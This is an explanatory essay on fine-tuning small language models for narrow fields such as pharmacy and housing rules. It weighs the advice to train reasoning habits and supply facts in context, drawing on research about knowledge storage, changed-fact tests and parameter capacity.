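# Fine-tuning small language models for narrow domains: teaching reasoning habits and supplying facts in the context

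## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to adapt small language models, which can run on a laptop or a single graphics card, to one field, such as pharmacy or insurance claims. A common piece of advice is to train the model in how to reason in the field and to supply the facts as text with each question. This advice depends on six separate claims about how language models store and use information, some much less obvious than others.

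### Weights and training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Software turns a text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, and turns the result into a prediction of the next token, which is a word or part of one. Repeating this step produces a whole answer. The weights stay fixed throughout, and the more of them a model has, the more memory it needs. At a common precision each parameter takes one byte, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can comfortably run a model with 8 billion parameters (Couch, 2026, *You probably don’t want to fine-tune*).

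Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and at every token adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. Nobody marks which parts of the text are worth keeping, and the model learns grammar, long division and the order of the kings of England by the same process.

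Fine-tuning continues from there with chosen examples, and takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a question paired with an answer, which the model learns to reproduce token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a cycle of sampling several answers to a prompt, scoring each with a grader, and then shifting the weights towards the answers that scored well.

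Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Those outputs can be probabilities or written answers, perhaps with a reasoning trace, the steps that the larger model wrote before its conclusion. Goedecke explains in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* why probabilities help so much. Ordinary text supplies only the token that came next, so every other guess, whether "forty" or "sausage", counts as equally wrong. A large model supplies a probability for every possible token, which gives the small one far more to learn from.

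Any of these methods can either change all of the model's original weights or freeze them and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter. An adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model may take up tens of megabytes, while the model itself takes up about 8 gigabytes. Couch estimates that training a modest adapter on 1,000 examples costs a few dollars. Changing all the weights costs more and can teach harder tasks, but it is more likely to damage the model's existing abilities.

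### Context and retrieval

The context is the text that a model receives with a question, and the context window is the limit on its length. In January 2023, the programmer Simon Willison had only about 4,000 tokens to work with in *How to implement Q&A against your documentation with GPT3, embeddings and Datasette*. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepts 128,000 tokens, or roughly 384 pages. Text in the context doesn't change the model's weights, so the user has to supply it again the next time.

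Most fields have more documents than fit in any model's context window, or at least more than anyone wants to pay to process with every question. Retrieval searches the documents for passages relevant to the question and puts only those in the context. OpenAI's *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022), a tutorial the company later revised, describes the usual method. A program splits the documents into short sections and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The program then converts each incoming question the same way, ranks the sections by how close their embeddings are to the question's, and includes the closest ones in the message to the model.

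In the tutorial, GPT-4o, whose training data stopped in October 2023, could not answer a question about which athletes had won the most gold medals at the 2024 Summer Olympics. It correctly answered a question about the medal table once a Wikipedia article on the Games was pasted into its context, including the tie between the United States and China at 40 golds each. Researchers call answering from the weights alone "closed-book" and answering with relevant documents in the context "open-book".

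### What counts as small, and why anyone wants it

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to be practical for one user. In 2025 that covered most models under 10 billion parameters. The size limit rises as hardware improves, and in June 2026 the newsletter item *Apple builds local/cloud models with Google* described the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as laptop-sized.

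Privacy is one reason to use a small model. A hospital or law firm may be unable to send its records to another company's servers, and *Big Reasoning with Small Models* (2025) names medicine and law as the fields where closed commercial models raise this concern most. An organisation can run a small model on its own machines and audit it directly. It can also keep the model for as long as it likes, whereas vendors withdraw old models when they release new ones.

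The NVIDIA paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one of 70 to 175 billion, and that fine-tuning it takes only a few GPU-hours. Couch objects that hardware also costs money when it sits idle, which those figures leave out. Renting one high-end graphics card around the clock costs about $44,000 a year. The same money buys about 96 billion tokens from Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a far more capable model, so a self-hosted specialist on that card would have to process 182,000 tokens a minute all year to break even. Couch concludes that most people should write a better prompt instead of fine-tuning. The calculation changes for people whose model runs on a laptop they already own, or whose data cannot leave the building, and the advice about habits and facts matters most to them.

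Small models have also improved very quickly. Couch reports that around the end of 2025, no model under 35 billion parameters could complete one simple coding task even once in ten attempts. By September 2026, a model with 8 billion parameters completed it eight times in ten.

### The argument in six premises

Suppose a hospital wants a small model to help its pharmacists. The maximum daily dose of a particular drug is a fact: the model cannot work it out from other things it knows, so somebody must store it in the weights or supply it. Checking a patient's other medicines before recommending anything is a reasoning habit, a way of proceeding that applies whichever drug is in question. (Real cases are not always so easy to sort.) The advice to the hospital is to train the checking and paste in the dose table. Set out as an argument, it runs:

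1. A small model has little room in its weights for facts.
2. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts to the weights.
3. Supplying the facts in the context works better.
4. Fine-tuning teaches reasoning habits well.
5. A small model can apply those habits to text it is given.
6. The habits work without much domain knowledge stored in the weights.

Therefore, to adapt a small model to a field, train the habits and supply the facts.

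Premises 1 to 3 are about facts, and the argument needs all three. A model's limited room for facts would not matter much by itself, because a narrow field might have few enough facts to fit. So the argument also needs fine-tuning to be a bad way of adding them. Even then, the context is the better place for facts only if models answer better from supplied text than from trained weights. Premise 3 is that they do, but this may depend on the model and the documents.

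Premise 5 connects the reasoning habits to the supplied facts. A model might learn excellent habits on textbook problems and still answer from memory when the dose table is in its context, and the hospital would then benefit from neither the training nor the table. Premise 6, which is easy to leave unstated, is that the pretrained model already has the basic understanding the task requires or can get it from the supplied text. To check for interactions, for example, the pharmacy model needs some grasp of what an interaction is and which line in the table applies to this patient.

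### Where the slogan came from

The advice to supply facts in the context is older than the advice to train reasoning. Searching first and then asking the model is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from a May 2020 paper. Ted Sanders of OpenAI wrote the best-known argument for preferring RAG to fine-tuning. It appears in the company's tutorial on embeddings-based search, and Willison quoted it on his blog on 15 April 2023.

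Sanders describes two ways for a model to acquire knowledge, through its weights or through its input. The tutorial compares fine-tuning on the material to studying for an exam a week ahead, because the model may later forget details or misremember things it never read. Putting the material in the message is "like taking an exam with open notes." Sanders therefore recommends fine-tuning for teaching specialised tasks and styles, and search for supplying facts.

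Sanders is well placed to know, but offers the analogy as practical guidance. The tutorial demonstrates only search-and-ask and doesn't compare it with a fine-tuned model. It also covers OpenAI's own GPT models rather than models that people run on a laptop, and OpenAI has since archived the page with a warning that it may be out of date.

The slogan came a few months later from Anyscale, a company that sells software for training and running AI models. In *Fine tuning is for form, not facts* (2023), Kadous and Hakhamaneshi told customers that fine-tuning works well for the style or form of language but poorly for new concepts. They had already shown that $7 of fine-tuning could make a model sound like Shakespeare. To test whether fine-tuning could also teach facts, they proposed replacing every "Romeo" in the Shakespeare text with "Bob" and fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model on the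 result. They then gave the model a prompt saying that Juliet loved someone whose name began with R, and four out of five completions named Romeo. When they changed the initial to B, the model produced Barnardine four times, Benvolio once and Bob not at all.

The test is weak evidence. It used only ten completions from one model, and a prompt that asks for Juliet's lover with an R almost determines the answer. More importantly, the experiment tried to overwrite a fact that appeared many times in the model's pretraining data. Adding a new fact is a different task and possibly an easier one. Kadous and Hakhamaneshi still reached the same practical conclusion as Sanders, which is to keep the facts in a separate store, look them up, and include them in the prompt.

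### From style to reasoning

So far the claim is only that fine-tuning should teach style and format, and that facts should come from somewhere else. An insurer could already use this approach to make new claim letters sound like its past ones. *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?*, Hamel's defense of fine-tuning based on his experience with client companies, makes nearly the same division, assigning "syntax, style and rules" to fine-tuning and context or current facts to retrieval. The word "rules" goes slightly beyond style, because a rule about when a claim is payable, unlike one about how to lay out a claim letter, comes close to reasoning.

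The strong claim, that fine-tuning can change how a model works through a problem, gained ground in December 2024, when OpenAI announced reinforcement fine-tuning for its reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to build specialized AI models for complex domains*, the company said that ordinary supervised fine-tuning copies style and tone, while the new method lets models develop new ways of "thinking" through problems from very few examples. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* includes among the early applications the correct use of complex rules on nuanced or extensive information, which is close to the pharmacist's job. As of June 2026, however, the service supported only o4-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers and not on a user's laptop.

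A similar claim was soon made about supervised fine-tuning. *One Weird Trick for Better Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues got a pretrained model to reason by fine-tuning it on only about 1,000 examples. If results like that carry over to small models and specialised fields, a hospital could afford to test the strong claim.

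The weak claim needs only premises 1 to 3 and the point that fine-tuning is good at style, while the strong claim needs all six premises. Neither the exam analogy nor the Bob experiment bears on whether fine-tuning teaches reasoning, or on whether a small model can then apply that reasoning to a document, so the 2023 slogan does not support training a small model to reason.

### The cognitive core

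Some people applied the same division of labour more ambitiously, to how models are built. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, complained that pretraining amounts to a closed-book test on reciting the internet. In a passage that Willison quoted, Karpathy said that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data, so models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because large models would be needed to rewrite that data into a better form.

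Karpathy named this goal the "cognitive core" on 27 June 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*. It would be a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time, by default, on every personal computer.

Karpathy explained the thinking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that during pretraining a model picks up knowledge and also, as an unrelated effect, develops general procedures for solving problems. He wants to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, which he suspects holds models back by making them rely on what they remember. In his view, the weights hold only a "hazy recollection" of the training text, while anything in the context is in working memory. A model asked about a book from memory will be roughly right,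 but it will answer much better with the chapter in its context.

Patel compared how much a model can store per token in its weights and in its context. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights have room for roughly 0.07 bits per training token. When the same model processes a token in its context, it builds up about 320 kilobytes of internal working data, some 35 million times as much. This ratio overstates the difference, because 320 kilobytes is the space the software sets aside, and a single token carries far less information than that. But at 0.07 bits per token, pretraining still has to compress its data severely.

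Karpathy guessed that a very good core might need only about a billion parameters, probably distilled from a much better model. It would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had gone further a few months earlier. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, the transcript of a 2025 event, he described his ideal as "a very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context", enough to hold all of a person's books, emails and conversations. He added that this was not possible at the time.

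Altman's and Karpathy's proposals differ somewhat from fine-tuning a small specialist, although people who recommend fine-tuning sometimes make them sound the same. Nobody ever customises the weights of Altman's ideal model, which rules out training it in a pharmacist's habits as well as in facts. Karpathy's core is a general model that learns to reason from better pretraining data and distillation, before any hospital receives it. Both men agree that facts belong in the context. Neither proposal is evidence that a few thousand examples from one field will teach a small model to reason in that field.

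But Karpathy also told Patel that "some basic curriculum needs to be there for knowledge", though nothing esoteric, because a model that had to look up everything could not think in its head. Goedecke is more doubtful and suspects that reasoning may not be separable from concrete facts at all. Even if Karpathy is right, someone has to decide how much pharmacology counts as basic for a pharmacist's assistant.

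## Telling a reasoning habit from a fact

To decide which parts of a field such as pharmacology to train into a model and which to supply in the context, a developer has to tell facts from reasoning habits. Facts are things the model cannot work out for itself, and reasoning habits apply whatever the facts are. The two are hard to tell apart because a correct answer looks the same whichever of them produced it.

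### The changed-fact test

Suppose a city's housing authority uses a small model to answer tenants' questions from its rules. Under one rule, a tenant who wants to leave must give 14 days' notice, counted from the day after the notice arrives. A tenant whose notice arrived on 3 March 2026 asks when the tenancy ends. With the rule in its context, the model correctly answers 17 March. It may have found the number in the rule and counted forward. But if its fine-tuning data contained hundreds of answers in which tenancies ended two weeks after notice, it might give the same date without the rule in its context.

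The test is to change the 14 in the supplied rule to 30 and ask again. A model that has learned the habit recomputes the date and answers 2 April, while one that has memorised the rule still answers 17 March.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which evaluates a method for turning documents into adapters, uses two versions of this test. In the first, the model answers the same question about two copies of a passage that differ only in the invented value each gives for one fact. It can't have memorised either value, so two correct answers mean it used the document. In the second, the passage contradicts a fact the model already gets right without help, such as the location of a famous landmark. The housing authority needs the second version, because fine-tuning may have taught its model the old rule.

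The prompt that *COFFEQA* (2026) uses to produce these rewritten passages requires changing as little as possible while updating every phrase that depends on the old answer. If the housing rules give 30 days in one clause and mention "the two-week period" in another, the test measures how the model handles contradictions. Length also matters. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. The passage made the false answer more probable in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. The authority should therefore test with the whole rule, as the model will see it in use.

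A model can also fail by giving an answer that matches neither the original facts nor the altered ones. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping totals and timelines consistent. They then asked nine models, three of them with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, every model's accuracy fell, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. When a model got such a question wrong, it gave the original answer only 1.0 to 3.2% of the time. Familiar names seem to make a passage easier to reason about, but the experiment does not identify why.

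A housing model that answers 3 April may be miscounting rather than reciting a rule it memorized, and the two errors need different training. I expect it to recite more than the models Tighidet and colleagues studied, because those were not fine-tuned on one set of rules.

Each amendment to a law creates a changed-fact test. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) describes a German tenant who, in February 2025, emails an objection to the termination of a lease. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since then an email has been enough. Models whose training data predated such amendments did badly when they had to answer from memory, and much better when a retrieval system supplied the version of the law in force on the relevant date. The failures from memory are not evidence about the models' reasoning habits, because the new rules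 were not in the training data. A changed-fact test measures a habit only if the changed fact is in the context.

### Hard cases

A notice period is clearly a fact, but much of what a professional knows is harder to classify.

Technical vocabulary seems to be a set of facts, since nobody can deduce which terms a field uses, and the authority can often supply the definitions. If the rules define "day" as a working day, the original 14-day notice ends on 23 March (assuming no public holidays), and changing the definition tests the model in the same way as changing the number of days. But the model must already understand the words in the definition, because the context can't define every word it uses.

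Rules of thumb often combine a fact with a habit. "An emailed objection is probably invalid, so check how the tenant sent it" was good advice for a German housing adviser in 2024. The claim about validity is now false, but the habit of checking how the tenant sent the objection is still sensible.

In a differential diagnosis, a doctor lists the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms and rules them out, usually starting with the most dangerous and the most likely. The procedure is general, but the order of the steps depends on facts, such as which conditions cause chest pain and how common each is locally. A developer could put a table of local frequencies in the context, change the numbers, and see whether the model reorders its list. However, much of what an experienced doctor knows about the order isn't recorded in any table.

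Exceptions are harder still. Courts generally apply the law in force when the events happened, but *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes that newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events, for instance to fill a gap in the older law. Checking for exceptions is a habit, and the list of exceptions is a set of facts. A sense of which exception usually matters is a summary of many past cases, and it can mislead. In another question from Prior and colleagues, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without asking an available judge. German police may now do this for certain traffic offences, but that exception took effect only in August 2017, so the order was unlawful. A model that had learned to look for the traffic exception first would get this wrong.

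*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a dataset built on a three-part legal test of criminal guilt: the elements of the offence, unlawfulness and culpability. The number and names of the parts are facts, and a legislature could add a fourth, but looking for evidence on each part in turn is a habit. A model with this habit would apply a fourth part if the supplied text included one.

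*LegalOne* (2026) trains models to memorise statutes and to analyse cases as separate tasks, on the grounds that a misremembered statute can spoil every later step. That is a good reason to get the wording right, but supplying the statute in the context would also achieve this, if the system can find the right one.

### A scale instead of two boxes

Most of these cases are general procedures that contain some domain content, so labeling each one a "habit" or a "fact" loses information. It is more useful to ask what would have to change for the item to become wrong.

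| Grade | Example for the housing model | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General habit | Reread the rule before giving a date | Nothing specific to housing |
| Domain procedure | Find the version in force on the relevant date, then check its exceptions | A change in how the legal system works |
| Background concept | What a tenancy or a notice is | A change in the field's basic ideas |
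| Rule of thumb | An emailed objection is probably invalid | A new rule, or a change in the typical case |
| Particular fact | The notice period is 14 days | A single amendment |

The lower an item is in the table, the stronger the case for supplying it in the context. Rules of thumb are hard to classify because they go out of date like facts but are often hard to write down.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) draws the lines differently. It separates "factual knowledge", which is tied to named people, places and organisations, from "domain-general knowledge", such as arithmetic or the concept of an election. This distinction suits the paper's experiments, which replace real names with invented ones, and it helpfully separates out background concepts. It works less well in pharmacy. A drug's generic name is a common noun, so on a literal reading the drug's maximum dose would be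 classed with arithmetic as domain-general knowledge.

### Why training text mixes the two

Karpathy complains that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge, which follows from how training works. A post on a tenants' forum might read, "They got your notice on the 3rd and it's 14 days, so you're out on the 17th." When pretraining adjusts the weights to predict "14", it helps store a fact, the length of the notice period. When it adjusts them to predict "17th", it can strengthen either counting forward by the stated number of days or a shortcut, always adding two weeks. If every example uses 14 days, both methods predict the text equally well, so training does not favour using the stated number.

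Fine-tuning has the same problem, and part of the solution is to vary the facts. If the notice period is 7 days in one example and 60 in the next, the model can predict the dates only by reading the rule. *COFFEQA* uses its rewritten passages as training data, and other researchers have tried splitting the training loss into knowledge and reasoning parts.

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, argue that the mixing does damage. They gave six models simple programming tasks in two deliberately strange languages, with the full rules and worked examples in the prompt. The models can easily sort five numbers in Python, but in one of the strange languages five of them never managed it and the sixth, OpenAI's o1, succeeded 1% of the time. They conclude that the models' reasoning was tied to familiar syntax. I find this only partly convincing,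 since a competent human programmer would also struggle to sort a list in a language with eight commands, and the models all date from 2024.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce the mixing of reasoning habits and facts. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes a form of pretraining that suppresses learning about named entities. The resulting models could recall almost no facts on their own, but answered questions from supplied text at least as well as ordinary models. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts about the world, improves particular algorithmic skills. Both methods change pretraining, which a housing authority is not going to do itself.

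### Which documents models draw on

If habits and facts are different, models might learn them from different documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of a model's answer would change if the developer had left a given document out of the training data. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual answers and 40 answers to simple mathematical problems.

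For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical problems, it appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although some of the answers and intermediate steps were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these problems tended to show how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, a document giving the method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

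A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence other slope problems with different numbers, but this mostly did not hold across different kinds of problem. In the terms of the table, the models seem to have learned domain procedures more than general habits. This is encouraging for training a model in how to handle tenancy questions, but less so for training it on mathematics instead.

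The study covers only easy mathematics and a small sample of the pretraining data, and its method, influence functions, gave mixed results in a later test. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best figure was 35%. In the models trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

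So Ruis and colleagues may have undercounted the documents that state a fact, which would strengthen their contrast. But factual answers may also depend on a good deal of loosely related text, which would weaken it. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test mathematical reasoning and used far smaller models, so their results neither confirm nor undermine the finding about procedures.

### Learning a fact and learning to reach it

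A model may hold a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts but missed more than a quarter when they answered without a reasoning trace. With a trace, models trained to reason before answering recalled 40 to 65% of the stored facts they had missed without one.

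Fine-tuning can improve a model's factual answers without adding any facts, which complicates the claim that it is bad at teaching them. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) showed how, using a tiny model and artificial data. Its real-world example is the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", which should continue with "Greece". A model has to infer that the pairs are about countries and then recall the right one. After pretraining, the tiny model could complete facts in the sentence patterns it had seen, but it scored close to zero on bare pairs like these. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on pairs covering half of the subjects. The model gained what they call "a new access mechanism" and learned to answer for the other half too, although the fine-tuning had not taught it those facts.

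This kind of learning can require very few training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) built a one-layer model with its facts in a frozen component and trained only the attention layer, which controls how much each token draws on the others. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. They also proved that the number needed grows far more slowly than the number of stored facts. The training examples made the task easier by naming the relation, such as "was born in", as an intermediate step. Real models are also much more complicated than either of these.

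The housing authority can check for the same effect by leaving some rules out of the fine-tuning data. If the model's closed-book answers on those rules also improve, it has become better at recalling what it had already stored in pretraining. A very small model may have little to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts they tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

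## How many facts a small model can store

The results for Gemma 3 fit premise 1, that a small model has little room in its weights for facts. Whether such a model could still store one hospital's dose table depends on how much a model of its size can hold and how much space the table needs.

### Two bits per parameter

Researchers measure how much a model can store in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a fact with 1,024 equally likely values takes ten bits. For real facts, it is hard to say how many values were possible or how likely each was, so nobody can simply count the bits stored in a model trained on internet text.

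Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by making up the facts. Their program invented up to 10 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. There were 200 possible birth cities, so a person's birth city took 7.6 bits to specify, and all six details took 47.6 bits. Since the program chose every detail at random, a model could not work out one from another. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the details up as short biographies and trained GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. The largest model had about 500 million parameters.

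They then checked what probability each trained model gave to the correct details. A model that gives the right birth city a probability of 1 in 200 has stored none of the 7.6 bits needed to identify it, and a model that gives it a probability of 1 has stored all of them. They added these amounts to the bits needed for the names and divided the total by the number of parameters. The best models stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter, whether they were deep or shallow, wide or narrow.

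The models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, where an exposure is one appearance in the training text, in any wording. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. Compressing the finished model to 8 bits per weight did not reduce the amount stored, but compressing it to 4 bits, as people often do to fit a model on a laptop, left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Irrelevant text caused the largest loss. When seven eighths of the training text described other people, who almost never appeared more than once, the models stored about 20 times less about the people in the useful biographies, at 100 exposures each. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful biography reduced that loss to a factor of two.

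*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives a later, higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The small models in that study trained on strings of 64 random tokens, each carrying 704 bits, and stopped memorizing at that limit however many more strings they saw. Part of the difference is probably that Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how biographies are worded, which makes 2 bits the better guide for facts written in prose. Both groups tested models far smaller than 3 billion parameters, so applying either figure to a model of that size means extrapolating, although the number of bits per parameter changed little across the sizes they tested.

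### What real models can recall

Real models learn from messy text, and nobody controls how often each fact appears. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how much such models recall, using 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't deduce. The questions are in seven tiers of obscurity, and range from the capital of Norway to which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into.

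Li compared the scores of 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of a model's size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy (an R² of 0.91). With *N* as the number of parameters in billions, the fitted line is

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ *N*

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The line gives 32% for a model with 3 billion parameters, 48% for 30 billion and 64% for 300 billion.

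Li also asked whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An earlier study had found that models' general capability per parameter doubles roughly every 3.5 months. If recall had kept pace, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Recall may still be improving slowly, since the data are compatible with a gain of up to 4 points a year.

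The first version of the paper, which Li produced in about four days with AI agents, had serious problems. It became known for its estimates of the sizes of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code didn't score answers the way the paper described, and that at least 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. But the lack of improvement over time held in every check they ran, including separate adjustments for each developer and each family of models. Li has since simplified the scoring and removed 89 questions.

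In the revised version, Li still sorted the questions into tiers by which of six increasingly large models could answer them, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selects for questions on which size helps, so 0.91 probably overstates how closely recall follows size in general. Results on SimpleQA, a factual test that Li did not design, partly ease this concern. Among the ten open models with published scores, accuracy followed size about as closely and barely changed over time.

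### Frontier mathematics with 3 billion parameters

Reasoning seems to need far fewer parameters than storing facts does. In June 2026 the Chinese company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained heavily on mathematics, programming and science problems. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 94.3 on AIME26, the 2026 edition of a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, matching models more than 200 times its size. The paper also reports that the model passed all the hidden tests on 123 of 128 first attempts at programming problems from contests held that April and May, which were too recent for it to have memorized.

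| Model | Parameters | AIME26 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | 90.2 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 91.7 | 91.9 |

Xu and colleagues also report scores of 97.1 on AIME26 and 72.9 on GPQA Diamond when the model generates 32 solutions to each problem and checks the main claims in each. Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, recommends keeping those scores separate from the ordinary ones because this method uses extra computation for every question.

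Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain the pattern. Solving a problem whose answer can be checked mostly involves searching, applying constraints and correcting mistakes. These few operations work on a huge number of problems, so they compress into a small set of weights. Broad knowledge consists of many separate facts and concepts, and covering more of them takes more weights. Xu and colleagues don't suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model can replace a large general one.

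The mathematics and programming scores are strong evidence for the first half of the hypothesis. The evidence for the second half is much weaker, because Weibo reports only one knowledge test, GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B and beat it by 6 points on that test, while GPT-OSS-20B is nearly seven times as large and beat it by about 1 point, so something besides size must matter. One possible factor is that Weibo started from a model built for programming, which may have been trained on less science.

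Researchers also disagree about what GPQA Diamond measures. Xu and colleagues list it under "Knowledge", whereas Li calls it "reasoning-heavy" and uses the rapid improvement in scores as evidence that reasoning compresses. If it mainly tests knowledge, small models have been gaining knowledge quickly, which contradicts the hypothesis. If it mainly tests reasoning, VibeThinker-3B's low score is weak evidence about knowledge. It probably tests both, and Li's own questions are much better evidence that broad knowledge needs parameters.

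### Would a pharmacy's facts fit?

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists rely on 100,000 facts, say 20 for each of 5,000 drugs, and that each fact takes 40 bits. That is generous, since a maximum dose with 1,000 equally likely values takes only 10 bits, and the six facts about each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people took fewer than 48 bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters holds 6 billion bits, so the pharmacy's 4 million bits would take up less than 0.1% of its capacity.

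The answer is much the same under the worse conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li measured:

| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Room in a 3-billion-parameter model | Share the pharmacy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 6 billion bits | 0.07% |
| The same, then compressed to 4-bit weights | 0.7 | 2.1 billion bits | 0.2% |
| 100 exposures per fact | 1 | 3 billion bits | 0.1% |
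| 100 exposures, seven eighths irrelevant text | 0.05 | 150 million bits | 3% |

Estimates for broad knowledge are much less settled. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model, would cover English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, but they did not measure how many bits those texts contain. Li cites a much more pessimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Either way, small models recall far less of human knowledge as a whole than large ones do.

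Premise 1 is therefore true of broad knowledge, but it is not by itself a reason for the hospital to keep its dose table out of the weights. The case for supplying the facts as text depends on how well fine-tuning teaches them and how hard they are to keep up to date.

Small models know so little about narrow subjects largely because each fact appears so rarely in the training text. Li found that for well-known places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. Text about a famous bridge nearly always names it but only occasionally says when it opened. A hospital's own dosing rules may not have appeared in the pretraining data at all.

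### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the 3-billion-parameter model as empty, but pretraining has presumably already filled it. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages until they ran out of room, and only then began to replace those details with more general patterns. Modern small models are trained on far more text than they could memorize, so they have presumably passed that point. The pharmacy's 4 million bits would have to go into weights the model already uses, where new facts can interfere with old ones, and the hospital can't predict from a bit count which old facts the model would lose.

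An adapter avoids part of this problem because it stores the new facts in separate weights. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on random strings and found that the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. On a tiny test model, most kinds of adapter could store only a few percent less when the frozen model was pretrained than when its weights were random.

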